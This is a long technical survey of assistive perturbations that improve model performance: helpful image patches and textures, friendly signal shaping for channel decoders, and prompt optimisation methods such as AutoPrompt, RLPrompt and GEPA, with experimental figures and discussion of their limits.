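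They then damaged the photographs in 15 ways, including blur, fog, snow, noise and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. They pasted the patch on first, so the damage affected it too. The same 5% patch raised accuracy by 31.7 percentage points on average. Neither the patch nor the classifier had been trained on these kinds of damage, apart from the routine variations that developers add to training images. Larger patches, up to 45% of the image, helped more.

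Since the helper knows the answer, a comparison with an untouched photograph is too easy. Salman and colleagues therefore tried other ways of adding the same information:

- **A QR code containing the category**, which separate software reads. Its results were not comparable to those of the patches.
- **The training photograph with the lowest loss in the category**, pasted in as a small picture. They included this to check that the optimised pattern does more than a good picture of a tiger would. A randomly chosen training photograph did worse than the lowest-loss one.
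- **A fixed pattern of random noise for each category**, with a classifier trained to recognise the patterns. This was weaker than the optimised patches on every kind of damage.

The QR test puts QR codes at a disadvantage. Even the smallest QR code has 21 squares along each side. A patch that covers 5% of a standard ImageNet picture is 50 pixels wide, which leaves about two pixels per square before any blur. A QR code can also hold far more than the ten bits needed to name one of 1,000 categories. A coarser code designed for so little information would be a fairer comparison.

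### A simulated jet and a simulated landing

Salman and colleagues made textures for a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a trailer truck, and tested them in AirSim, a Microsoft simulator that produces realistic city scenes. They placed each object at five locations and photographed it from 1,000 camera positions around each location, in clear and bad weather. The classifier recognised the objects more often with the new textures in all conditions. They trained the textures on ResNet-50 and tested them with ResNet-18, so the benefit carried over between these two closely related networks.

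The ordinary jet was hard to see in the simulator, so any brighter paint might have helped the classifier recognise it. Salman and colleagues tested this with a plain white jet, which the classifier recognised even less often than the ordinary one.

In the landing test, a drone looks straight down at a landing pad. A network estimates how far the pad is from the drone in two directions, a controller turns the estimate into a change of velocity, and the process repeats until the drone is over the pad. The network had learned from a dataset of 20,000 simulated images. The program left the network unchanged and adjusted the surface of the pad to reduce the squared error of the network's estimates. Salman and colleagues found that, in simulated fog, the drone landed correctly more often on the new pad and took less time.

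The landing test is their strongest result on the question of label leakage. The correct answer is the pad's position relative to the drone, which changes in every frame as the drone moves, while the paint stays the same. The paint therefore can't encode the answer and can only make the pad's position easier for the network to work out from the picture. However, the evidence comes from a simulator and from a network that learned to locate pads in that simulator.

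### Printed patches on real objects

Salman and colleagues also printed four of the patches on an inkjet printer and taped them to household objects. They photographed each object with a phone from 18 positions, once with the patch and once without, and gave the pictures to ResNet-18. They report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of photographs:

| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
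|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car ("racer") | 4 of 18 (22%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Eggnog container | 4 of 18 (22%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Coffee pot | 7 of 18 (39%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Toy warplane | 12 of 18 (67%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |

In total, the classifier got 27 of 72 photographs right without the patches and 48 with them. The racing car accounts for 11 of the 21 additional correct answers, and the coffee pot and the warplane for three each. The test shows that a printed patch can work, but with only one example of each object, one printer and one classifier, it is too small to show how much improvement to expect from a new object.

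### Markers that need their own reader

Robots have long used fiducial markers, which are fixed patterns printed and placed in a scene as reference points. AprilTags, a common kind, are black-and-white squares that look like coarse QR codes. A dedicated program finds the square, reads the number encoded in it and calculates the camera's position from the square's apparent shape.

Salman and colleagues point out that such markers need a vision system built to look for them, while their own patterns work with an existing model. They also note that AprilTags leave uncertainty about orientation, are less accurate at some viewing angles and have a short detection range. A system can't read a marker that the camera can't see, whereas a classifier can still recognise an object whose patch is out of view.

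For a drone operator, though, installing a marker reader is a small job. The marker's designer doesn't need any model's weights, any drone with the reader can use the marker, and it still works after the operator retrains or replaces the drone's neural network. The optimised landing pad fits one network and may need repainting when that network changes. Salman and colleagues compared their patches with QR codes but not with AprilTags, which a robotics engineer would normally choose, so it remains unclear whether the optimised pad would work better than an AprilTag.

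### A sticker as a name tag

The main objection to these patches is that they may cause label leakage. The designer makes one patch per category, so every racing car gets the same one, whatever it looks like. A classifier could therefore identify the category from the patch and make little use of the car's appearance.

A sticker that helps a classifier recognise one object can act as an attack when it is placed on another. Suppose that a classifier's score for "racer" is the sum of the object's contribution and the sticker's, and that it outputs "racer" when the sum is positive. A toy racing car seen from an awkward angle contributes −1 and the sticker adds 3, so the total is +2 and the classifier is right. A coffee pot contributes −2, so with the same sticker its total is +1 and the classifier labels it a racing car. Real networks don't add up evidence so simply, but nothing in the method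 prevents this outcome.

The methods themselves suggest that the worry is justified. Salman and colleagues adapted theirs from adversarial patches, which are stickers that make a classifier output a label chosen by the attacker. In Pestana and colleagues' algorithm, the designer enters a target label. The object's own label produces what they call an assistive texture, and any other label produces a deceptive one.

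*Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a patch that works purely as a label. The patch is a coloured border around an object such as a traffic sign. In the first stage of training, the border surrounds an empty image, and the program adjusts the border until a network assigns the image to the right category using only the border. Later stages use real photographs. In one comparison, adding the empty-image stage raised accuracy on damaged photographs from 61.73% to 71.21%.

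Even so, a helpful patch may work less well as an attack than a patch trained to be one. An attacker trains a patch to outweigh the object underneath, whereas Salman and colleagues trained each patch only on pictures of its own category, where the object and the patch support the same answer. They don't report pasting the tiger patch onto photographs of other animals or onto empty backgrounds, which could measure the difference.

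The owner of an object may want a sticker that simply labels it. People label jars because it is easier to read "salt" than to recognise salt, and nobody considers this cheating. A factory that wants its robot to pick up the right part has no reason to care whether the robot recognises the part or the sticker.

This reply works if the owner knows the correct answer in advance, the answer stays the same while the sticker is on, and nobody has both the means and a reason to move or copy the sticker. A labelled part inside a locked factory meets all three conditions. If the robot also has to find cracked parts, the second condition fails, because a part can crack after someone labels it. A sticker that makes the network more confident in "intact gear" would then hide the crack. On a public road, the third condition is doubtful, because anyone could photograph the border of a speed-limit sign,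 print it and fix it around a different sign.

The landing pad needs less of this defence. A copied pad in the wrong place could mislead a drone, as a copied AprilTag could, but the pattern on the real pad helps the network work out something the owner could not have known beforehand.

### When the model belongs to somebody else

A patch is much more useful if it also works on models its designer has never seen. Cars from many companies may pass the same traffic sign, and those companies may not share their models' weights with the sign's designer.

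Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with four networks. They designed patches on one network at a time, using their own method and Salman and colleagues', and then tested the patched images on all four. The table shows accuracy on undamaged images with the patches designed on VGG-16.

| Network doing the classifying | No patch | Salman and colleagues' method | Wang and colleagues' method |
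|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 92.67% | 99.60% | 99.98% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.65% | 81.07% | 84.03% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 92.33% | 66.32% | 69.85% |
| MobileNet-V3 | 93.65% | 69.58% | 77.64% |

The patch helped the network it was designed for and harmed the other three. Patches designed on each of the other networks also lowered the accuracy of every network except their own on undamaged images. Some of the harm may come from covering pixels, since the patch takes up a fifth of a very small image. Testing a plain grey patch of the same size would show how much of the harm this explains.

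The method designs the border on all four networks together. In each round, the program improves a separate copy of the border for each network. It then adjusts the shared border so that the correlations between parts of the patched image resemble those in the four copies. It measures these correlations with a Gram matrix, a table of how closely the colours match at every pair of positions in the image. The idea is that different networks respond to similar large-scale patterns, even when they differ on details.

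The shared border raised VGG-16's accuracy on damaged images from 54.67% to 91.02%, and ResNet-50's from 51.51% to 76.04%. Both networks were used to design the border, so these figures don't measure how well it works on other networks. Wang and colleagues report that borders designed using more networks worked better on networks left out of the design.

Wang and colleagues printed borders for three real traffic signs and photographed the signs from nine positions in each of four conditions: unaltered, with simulated snow, with altered brightness and with an adversarial patch stuck on. Going by the published percentages, ResNet-50 recognised the sign in 51 of 108 photographs without the border and 75 of 108 with it. With patches made by Salman and colleagues' method, it recognised 46, slightly fewer than with the bare signs. However, each individual comparison rests on nine photographs, and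 Wang and colleagues chose the settings for Salman and colleagues' method.

*Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses a harder task, in which a model has to find every object in a picture, draw a box around each one and name it. Its example is a pedestrian wearing a raincoat printed with a pattern that should make the person easier for self-driving cars to detect in fog.

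The training program pastes a patch at the centre of every object of the chosen category and scales it to half the length of the shorter side of the object's bounding box. It then adds up the detector's errors in naming the objects and placing the boxes, and changes the patch to reduce the total. When people in a picture overlap, the program corrects only the visible parts of their patches.

A patch of this kind can show a model where an object's bounding box should be and roughly how large, as well as what the object is, because the patch sits at the object's centre and is scaled to its size. Si and colleagues intended this, and found that the patches still helped when placed off centre and when only some of the objects in a picture had one.

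Si and colleagues explain that help transfers less easily than harm in this task because a helper has to get both the name and the box right, while an attacker only has to spoil one of them. In the supplementary material to *Angelic Patches*, they report that patches made for Faster R-CNN did not work well on SSD, another widely used detector, and that SSD patches did not work well on Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN patches gave small gains on three further detectors, and SSD patches transferred much worse. But when the program alternated between Faster R-CNN and SSD during training, the patch improved detection on both, and also on the three detectors not used to design it. This is better evidence of help for a stranger's model than Wang and colleagues' main results, though it comes from patches that software pasted into photographs.

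For the physical test, Si and colleagues printed patches for cups, bottles, laptops and people, filmed each in four places, with about 100 frames per video, and then added artificial frost to the frames. The table averages their published results over the 16 combinations of object and place. A detection counts only if the detector is confident and its box fits well.

| Detector | Clear, no patch | Clear, patch | Frost, no patch | Frost, patch |
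|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 96.9% | 97.3% | 26.6% | 55.8% |
| SSD | 81.2% | 87.9% | 14.5% | 44.2% |

The patches made little difference to Faster R-CNN on clear frames, where it already found almost everything, and about doubled its success under frost. The test was favourable because Si and colleagues had used both detectors, and the same kind of frost, to train the patches. Patches help more when the damage is known in advance. On ordinary photographs with added frost, patches trained with frost raised Faster R-CNN's average precision, a standard detector score from 0 to 100, from 14.0 to 22.0, while patches trained without it raised the score from 14.3 to 17.8.

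The networks in all these experiments date from about 2014 to 2020, and patterns tuned to them may have no effect on newer vision models. Many newer models can read printed words, so an owner who wants a model to recognise an object could first try writing the object's name on it.

Si and colleagues leave open whether the patches work in real fog and frost. They also call for tests of whether patches interfere with the detection of other objects in realistic scenes, such as pedestrians who aren't wearing one. They saw no such harm on average, but a patched raincoat would be a poor safety device if it made people near the wearer harder to detect.

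## A radio transmitter that alters its signal to suit the receiver's decoder

The designer of a sticker can't know how foggy it will be or what angle a camera will see it from, so the pattern has to work on average. A radio transmitter has a similar problem. Once its signal leaves the antenna, noise changes it in ways the transmitter can't control, and the receiver has to recover the message from what arrives. Kurmukova and Gunduz (2024), in *Friendly Attacks to Improve Channel Coding Reliability*, showed that a transmitter can reduce a particular receiver's errors by adjusting its signal to suit that receiver. They call this a friendly attack.

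### Codewords, noise and decoders

An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. The message and the extra bits form a codeword. A simple code takes two message bits and adds a third so that the number of 1s is even. For example, the message 10 becomes the codeword 101. Practical codes use many overlapping rules of this kind, called parity checks. A (64, 32) code turns 32 message bits into a codeword of 64 bits.

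The transmitter then modulates the codeword, turning the bits into symbols, the values it will send. In the simplest scheme, a 0 becomes +1 and a 1 becomes −1, so 101 becomes −1, +1, −1. The channel adds a random amount of noise to each symbol. Suppose the receiver gets −0.9, +1.2 and +0.1. From the signs alone, it would read 100, which breaks the parity rule. The third value is closest to zero, so its bit is the least certain, and changing that bit to 1 satisfies the rule. The program that makes such corrections is called the decoder.

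*Recent Advances in Deep Learning for Channel Coding* (Matsumine and Ochiai, 2024) describes decoding as essentially a classification problem. The noisy signal is the input, the message is the label, and every possible message is a category. With 32 message bits, there are about 4.3 billion categories. Engineers measure a decoder's mistakes by its bit error rate, the share of message bits decoded incorrectly, or its block error rate, the share of messages with at least one wrong bit.

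Comparing the signal with every possible codeword would take far too long for most codes, so decoders use approximations. A common one is belief propagation:

1. For each bit, the receiver computes the logarithm of the probability of a 0 divided by the probability of a 1, given the value that arrived. The sign gives the likelier bit, and the size gives the confidence.
2. For each bit in a parity check, the decoder uses the other bits in that check to compute what this one should be, and with what confidence.
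3. It adds up the evidence about each bit from the received value and from all the checks that include the bit.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds and reads the answer from the signs.

Engineers designed this procedure by hand, and it has no trained weights. It works well for long low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, in which each check covers only a few bits. It works less well for polar codes, another widely used family, because their checks form many short loops, and evidence about a bit can travel around a loop and be counted again.

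### A limit on power

The transmitter knows the message and the decoder but not the noise to come. Let S be the modulated codeword, a the change to it, z the noise, m the message and f the receiver. The transmitter's problem is then:

Choose the a that minimises the average, over the noise z, of L(f(C(S + a) + z), m).

C is a scaling factor that keeps the total power within the original limit. It replaces the perturbation budget ε. A single symbol can change a lot if changes to other symbols compensate.

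For example, if the transmitter sends four symbols of amplitude 1, their total power is the sum of the squared amplitudes, which is 4. It could instead send amplitudes of 0.8, 0.8, 1.166 and 1.166 with the same total power (0.64 + 0.64 + 1.36 + 1.36 = 4).

By itself, this change causes more sign errors. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 flips the sign of a symbol of amplitude 1 about 2.3% of the time. With the change, it flips the weaker symbols 5.5% of the time and the stronger ones 1.0%, for an average of 3.2%. Any other uneven division of the same power also produces more wrong signs than an even one. So if the receiver ends up making fewer mistakes, the decoder must be the reason. It may rely heavily on some positions to repair the others. Kurmukova and Gunduz interpret their method this way, as giving more power to the symbols that matter most for correcting errors.

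They also give a geometric explanation. A decoder divides the space of possible signals into regions, one for each message. If the decoder is imperfect, the standard codeword may lie off-centre in its region, where a little noise can push it out. The friendly change moves the codeword towards the middle.

### Finding the change

Kurmukova and Gunduz adapted the iterative fast gradient method, a close relative of projected gradient descent. Their version works as follows.

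1. The program starts with the codeword made entirely of zeros and makes many copies of its signal.
2. It adds fresh random noise to each copy, decodes all of them and records the error rate.
3. For each copy, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the transmitted symbols, passing back through the decoder and the noisy channel.
4. It averages these gradients and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
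5. It decodes the changed signal with the same noise as before. If the error rate has fallen, it keeps the step, and otherwise it discards it.
6. It returns to step 2 until it has kept the planned number of steps. The transmitter rescales the result to meet the power limit.

The usual attack takes only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves by the same amount. This version uses the gradient itself, so more important symbols move further.

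The averaging in step 4 matters because the transmitter needs a change that helps against noise it hasn't seen. With too few copies, the program can fit the change to the particular noise it drew. Kurmukova and Gunduz got their best results with 100 to 500 copies and 500 to 5,000 steps, but on some decoders this setting failed because the change still fit the particular noise. Running a short search thousands of times, grouping the resulting changes by similarity and picking the best was more robust. They suggest that this helps when several changes would work, since a single search may end up between them.

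The search produced the best changes at noise levels where 10% to 50% of blocks failed. There is little to improve when noise is very low, because the decoder makes almost no errors, and with too much noise it can't extract anything from the signal.

The program needs to run only once for each code and decoder. Because these codes are linear, the pattern that helps the all-zero codeword also helps every other codeword once the signs are adjusted. With the two-level modulation described above, the formula reduces to multiplying symbol i by the same factor, 1 + a_i, for every message. The transmitter could therefore store one list of amplitudes and needs no gradients while it is sending. Kurmukova and Gunduz found all their changes on the all-zero codeword and tested them on random codewords.

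The change doesn't leak the label, because the list of amplitudes is the same for every message. The message is still in the signs, as it was before the change. Even if the change did carry the label, nobody could object, because conveying the label is the whole purpose of a transmitter.

### What the simulations found

Kurmukova and Gunduz tested the method in simulation on several codes, channels and decoders. Three of the decoders contain trained networks. Neural belief propagation adds trained weights to the hand-designed procedure, neural BCJR is a network that imitates the best known decoder for convolutional codes, and the error correction code transformer (ECCT) uses the same network architecture as large language models.

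| Code | Channel | Decoder | Effect of the friendly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDPC (64, 32) | Random noise | Belief propagation, 3 or 5 rounds | Fewer bit and block errors |
| Polar (64, 32) | Random noise | Belief propagation, plain and neural | Fewer bit errors, with a larger gain for the plain version |
| Polar (64, 32) | Random noise | ECCT | About 10% fewer bit and block errors at low noise |
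| Polar (64, 32) | Fading, in which the strength of each symbol also varies | Belief propagation, 3 or 5 rounds | Fewer errors, with a larger gain at 3 rounds |
| Polar (512, 256) | Random noise | Belief propagation, plain and neural | Fewer bit errors, but no fewer block errors for the neural version |
| Convolutional (200, 100) | Random noise, with and without strong bursts | Neural BCJR | Fewer errors |

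The paper presents most of these results as curves and gives a number for only one reduction, the 10% for ECCT, which it describes as barely visible on the graph.

The results for belief propagation show that friendly inputs can help decoders other than trained networks. The method needs a decoder that has a usable gradient and makes avoidable mistakes. Belief propagation meets both conditions when it stops after three rounds. With more rounds, it gets closer to the best possible decoder, and Kurmukova and Gunduz say it becomes harder to improve. A receiver that is able to run more rounds might therefore gain as much from doing so as from an altered signal.

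However, many receivers can't be changed, and Kurmukova and Gunduz focus on these. A mobile network or digital television broadcaster could improve reception without upgrading anyone's phone or television. In their tests, adjusting the signal for a plain belief propagation decoder that runs a few rounds also reduced bit errors more than adding trained weights to the decoder did.

For the longer polar code with the neural decoder, the friendly change reduced the number of wrong bits but not the number of failed messages. A receiver that throws away any message containing an error would therefore gain nothing from it.

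All of this evidence comes from simulated channels. Matsumine and Ochiai point out that designs based on mathematical channel models always differ somewhat from what the real environment requires, and a list of amplitudes tuned to one kind of noise may work less well with another.

### Training a network to shape the signal

*TransCoder* (Kurmukova, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2025) trains a small transformer to shape each codeword individually, rather than applying one fixed list of amplitudes to all of them. The transformer takes in the modulated codeword in blocks of a few symbols, compares the blocks and produces a new value for every symbol. A final stage keeps the average power within the limit and learns how to divide that power among the positions.

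The full system also has two networks at the receiver. One cleans up the incoming signal before it reaches the ordinary decoder. The other combines the received signal with the decoder's first output and passes the result back to the decoder, which decodes again. Training passes gradients through the ordinary decoder without changing it. Engineers can also install only the transmitter's network, which then serves as a trained helper for a fixed receiver, much like the calibrater that Ye and colleagues placed in front of an image classifier.

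The table shows how the transmitter's network performs on BCH codes, an older family to which belief propagation is poorly suited. Results are in failed blocks per 10,000 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 decibels, converted from the published logarithms. The last column shows the results when the signal is unaltered and the best of the large transformer decoders in the comparison replaces the receiver's decoder.

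| BCH code | Belief propagation, 40 rounds | Same decoder, transmitter network added | Full TransCoder | Large transformer decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (31, 16) | 52 | 7.8 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| (63, 36) | 299 | 20 | 5.6 | 13 |
| (63, 45) | 50 | 11 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| (63, 51) | 148 | 54 | 22 | 2.1 |

On the (63, 36) code, changing only the transmitter cut failures by a factor of about 15. But a better decoder reduced them more than the transmitter's network did on all four codes, so much of the gain comes from compensating for a decoder that is poorly suited to the code.

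With LDPC codes, which suit belief propagation, Kurmukova and colleagues found no significant improvement from the transmitter's network alone. The full system still helped, mostly through the receiver. On the (384, 192) code at 5 decibels, the two receiver networks cut failures from about 8.6 per million blocks to 0.16. With the transmitter's network added, the figure was 0.19.

The transmitter's network has about 10,000 trained parameters and each receiver network about 15,000, against 1.2 million for ECCT. Kurmukova and colleagues call the amount of computation comparable to that of traditional decoders, but by their own count for the (121, 60) LDPC code, the full system takes a hundred times as many operations as belief propagation. Forty rounds of belief propagation take about 29,000 additions or multiplications. One use of the transmitter's network takes 444,000, and the full system,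 which uses a receiver network four times, takes about 2.9 million, a hundredth of what ECCT needs. At 6 decibels, the full system lowers the failures from belief propagation's 20 or so per million blocks to 8. The networks also take the noise level as an input, which a receiver estimates anyway but a transmitter would have to get from the receiver.

### When the transmitter has the wrong decoder in mind

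A broadcaster sends one signal to many receivers, and communication standards generally fix the code but let manufacturers choose the decoder, so a signal shaped for one decoder will often reach another. In the four-symbol illustration, the uneven amplitudes raised the share of wrong signs from 2.3% to 3.2%. A decoder that doesn't rely on the strengthened symbols would have this higher error rate without any benefit.

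Research on attacks gives some idea of how much decoders have in common. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, designed harmful perturbations against ECCT and tested them on other decoders. They used projected gradient descent to make a separate perturbation for each received signal, and also made a single "universal" perturbation for all signals. The table gives their results for the (121, 60) LDPC code at 6 decibels, as the average number of blocks per failure.

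| Decoder | No perturbation | Universal perturbation | Separate perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT | 11,000 | 800 | 17 |
| CrossMPT, another transformer | 17,000 | 880 | 55 |
| DDECC, a diffusion-based network | 14,000 | 950 | 73 |
| Min-sum, a simplified belief propagation | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| Sum-product, standard belief propagation | 15,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

The perturbations transferred well from one neural decoder to another but poorly to belief propagation. If helpful changes transfer the same way, a signal altered to suit a transformer decoder would give little help to a receiver that uses belief propagation.

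The size of the gap is uncertain because one control result is hard to explain. Lei and colleagues also added random noise of the same strength as the attacks, which they describe as a thousandth of the signal's energy. That would raise the noise power by about half a percent, which should cause roughly 10% more ECCT failures, judging by how quickly its errors fall as the noise decreases. They report about three times as many failures for ECCT and hardly any change for belief propagation. The perturbations may have been larger than stated, or the two groups of decoders may not have faced quite the same test.

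Belief propagation may also be less robust than it looks. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) reports that, at 5 decibels, very confident inputs saturate the procedure so much that its gradient almost vanishes. An attack with 100 steps did no better there than one with a single step, which suggests that the attacks had too little gradient to follow. Lei and colleagues designed their perturbations on ECCT, so a vanishing gradient in belief propagation can't explain why they transferred poorly. But the transfer test doesn't show how well belief propagation would resist an attack designed for it. A helper faces the same vanishing gradient, which fits Kurmukova and Gunduz's finding that searches at low noise seldom produce a useful change.

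An attack is also an imperfect guide to how a transmitter could help the decoder. Lei and colleagues' attacker alters the signal after the noise has been added and can fit each perturbation to the signal that arrived, whereas a transmitter has to choose its changes before the noise is added.

Only a few studies have directly measured whether a change designed for one decoder also helps another. Kurmukova and Gunduz found that a change designed for plain belief propagation also improved neural belief propagation, which differs only in its weights, with the same code and the same number of rounds. For polar codes, Kurmukova and colleagues trained TransCoder with successive cancellation, a decoder that settles the bits one at a time, and then used it with a version that keeps eight candidate answers. On the (128, 64) code at 6 decibels, failures with the second decoder fell from about 10 per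 million blocks to 2, although part of this gain came from the network at the receiver.

Both cases involve closely related decoders. None of these studies reports what happens when a signal shaped for a transformer reaches a receiver that uses belief propagation, or the reverse. A broadcaster would need to know this first. Testing it would take little effort because it only requires running the stored amplitudes through a different decoder.

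## Prompts and interfaces tuned to make a model do a whole task better

Kurmukova and Gunduz's transmitter can use one list of amplitudes for every message it sends. Similarly, a helper can write one prompt, a text that goes with every question in a language model's task, or design one border to put around every picture an image classifier sees. The shared prompt or border stays the same whatever the answer is, so it can't leak individual labels.

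### An average over many questions

Write p for the prompt, x for a question and y for its label. The helper's problem is then:

Choose the p that minimises the average, over the questions in the task, of L(f(p, x), y).

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) states it almost this way, but with a sum instead of the average. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The helper needs labels for the questions used in tuning, but nobody needs the label of a new question.

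A prompt can still contain answers to the tuning questions. If a helper tunes on 100 questions and lists all 100 answers in the prompt, the loss on those questions will fall to almost nothing, but the model will be no better at the 101st. Researchers therefore keep a separate set of test questions. Kim and colleagues' shared pixel perturbation lacked this check. Many methods also use a third set, the validation set, to choose among candidate prompts. The chosen prompt's validation score tends to be too high because the prompt may have won partly by luck, so only the test score is a fair measure of its performance.

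For one change to help many inputs, the model also has to be nonlinear. In the logistic example, a change that adds 1 to one input's score does the same for every input. It corrects inputs labelled +1 that score between −1 and 0, but it makes the model misclassify inputs labelled −1 in the same range. More generally, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) explain in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* that the fixed part of the input only adds a constant to a linear model's output, whereas it can change how a deep network processes the rest of the input.

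### Borders that give an image model a new task

Elsayed and colleagues got networks trained on ImageNet to count squares. They placed a small picture of one to ten squares in the middle of a larger image and filled the surrounding area with a pattern. They matched the first ten ImageNet categories to the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. They then adjusted the pattern by gradient descent until the network chose the right category for each number of squares.

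The six networks counted correctly in 97.6% to almost 100% of the test pictures. With other borders, they correctly classified 95% to 98% of new MNIST digits and 59% to 69% of new CIFAR-10 photographs. They also correctly classified about 97% of digits whose pixels had been shuffled, which look nothing like the photographs the networks were trained on.

Elsayed and colleagues called this adversarial reprogramming because an outsider could use it to run their own tasks on somebody else's image service. The outsider may not need the model's weights, since later work, summarised in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), did the same with only query access.

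A helper could steer untrained networks by changing each image separately, but a single border shared by all images mostly worked badly on them. Of the six untrained networks that Elsayed and colleagues tried, four got only 10% to 19% of the digits right, and a fifth got 45%. This suggests that a shared border usually relies on something the network has learned. But the sixth network got 93%, and borders were hard to train on untrained networks, so the search may have missed borders that would have worked on some of the others. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) calls it largely a mystery when and why reprogramming is possible.

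Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) used the same technique to help a model in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, and called it visual prompting. Their border is 30 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 image, so the helper chooses 69,840 colour values. They tested it mainly on CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "This is a photo of a cat".

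Averaged over 12 sets of test images, CLIP's accuracy rose from 54.2% with the phrases alone to 78.2% with a border added. Training a new final layer on CLIP's outputs gave 83.1%, and retraining the whole model gave 86.9%, but both require access to the model's internals whenever it is used. As with single images, the border helped most where the model was weak. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy rose from 5.1%, which is worse than guessing, to 88.4%. On food and pets, which CLIP already recognised well, accuracy fell by about a percentage point.

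The border also worked on images from new sources. Bahng and colleagues trained one to help CLIP find tumours in tissue samples and tested it on samples from other hospitals. Accuracy was 89.8% with the border, compared with 83.3% for the retrained model. They suggest that leaving the weights alone makes it harder to learn accidental features of the training images. But on ordinary image classifiers, adding a border was about 40 percentage points less accurate than training a new final layer.

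### Early text prompts that looked like nonsense

Text is harder to tune than pixels because a word can't change by a small amount. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and convert each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the gradient with respect to these numbers to decide which tokens to try.

1. The program puts a few placeholder tokens next to every question.
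2. It computes the gradient of the probability of the correct answer with respect to the embedding of one placeholder.
3. It uses this gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would help in that position, and lists the most promising 10 or 100.
4. It tries each of these on real examples, keeps the best and moves on.

When the language model RoBERTa judged whether film reviews were positive, its best prompt was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", chosen by a program and followed by a blank for the model to fill. RoBERTa scored 91.4% on test reviews with this prompt, against 85.2% with a sentence that Shin and colleagues had written by hand. The prompt may not account for all of the gain, because the program also chose which words in the blank counted as positive or negative, while the handwritten version used "fantastic" and "terrible".

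In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to write prompts one token at a time, without using the gradient of the model being prompted. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores on its own attempts, and rewarded the network according to how far the correct answer's probability exceeded that of the most probable wrong answer. With 16 labelled examples per category, five-token prompts averaged 75.8% over seven classification tasks, compared with 68.6% for handwritten prompts and 56.7% for AutoPrompt.

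These prompts were also mostly gibberish. One prompt for changing a sentence's sentiment was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When Deng and colleagues forced the prompts to be fluent, the rewritten sentences kept much less of the original content.

Even so, the gibberish prompts often worked on other models. Deng and colleagues report that prompts found on small models work well on larger ones, while the reverse causes sharp drops. But larger models tend to score higher with any prompt, so it is better to compare each result with the receiving model's score on its own prompt. With their prompts swapped, the smallest and largest versions of RoBERTa both scored about 77% on film reviews. This was less than two points below the small model's score with its own prompt, but almost 14 points below the large model's.

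In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) looked for unreadable prompts that produce similar responses to readable ones. They collected 100 responses to a request such as "Name two ways to aerate soil", then used a method related to AutoPrompt's word search to find the text that made those responses most probable. One result was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". It came much closer to the original than a clear paraphrase written by GPT-4 did, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

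Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of these twins, found on the open model Vicuna, to other models and had GPT-4 rate the responses. GPT-4 got the top rating on 62, Gemini Pro on 75 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. The search had started from GPT-4's paraphrases, and the soil prompt still contains "aerate soil", which may help explain why some twins work on other models.

*Evil twins are not that evil* supports this reading. Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) found that they could delete tokens from 73% of such prompts without changing the response. The last token mattered most and usually led naturally into the response. Other important tokens were loosely related in meaning to the response, and many of the rest could be replaced by unrelated ones. They add that using such prompts to improve task performance has become "somewhat obsolete", since newer models respond well to ordinary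 language.

### GEPA: rewriting instructions after reading the mistakes

Once models could follow long instructions, they could also write them. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads what went wrong and revises the prompt accordingly. The method works on systems with several steps, each with its own prompt, and needs only the ability to run the model.

1. The program starts with a simple prompt for each step and runs the system on a few training questions.
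2. It records the reasoning, any tool outputs, the score and written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
3. A language model reads this record with the current prompt, works out what caused the failures and writes a new prompt for one of the steps.
4. The program runs the same questions again. If the score has risen, it keeps the new version and tests it on the validation set.
5. It chooses a version to revise next and repeats the process until it has used up its budget of runs.

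In step 5, GEPA chooses from every version that does best on at least one validation question, favouring those that lead on many. A program that always revises the version with the highest average can get stuck improving one idea. On four tasks, GEPA's method raised the average score by 12.4 points, against 6.1 when the program always revised the version with the highest average.

One of the tasks, HotpotQA, has questions that need facts from several documents. The system searches once, summarises what it finds and searches again. The starting prompt for the second search just asked for a query. GEPA's version includes the instruction to look for what the first search missed. In its example, the summary has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the second query should be for the region. A person could have written this advice and can check it.

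Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes a model's weights to make its better attempts more likely. They used two models, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini. HoVer tests whether a model can check claims against documents, IFBench tests whether it can follow precise instructions, and PUPA tests whether it can use an outside model without revealing private information. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math contain math problems. All figures are test scores out of 100.

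| Task | Qwen3 8B, starting prompt | Qwen3 8B, GRPO | Qwen3 8B, GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, starting prompt | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
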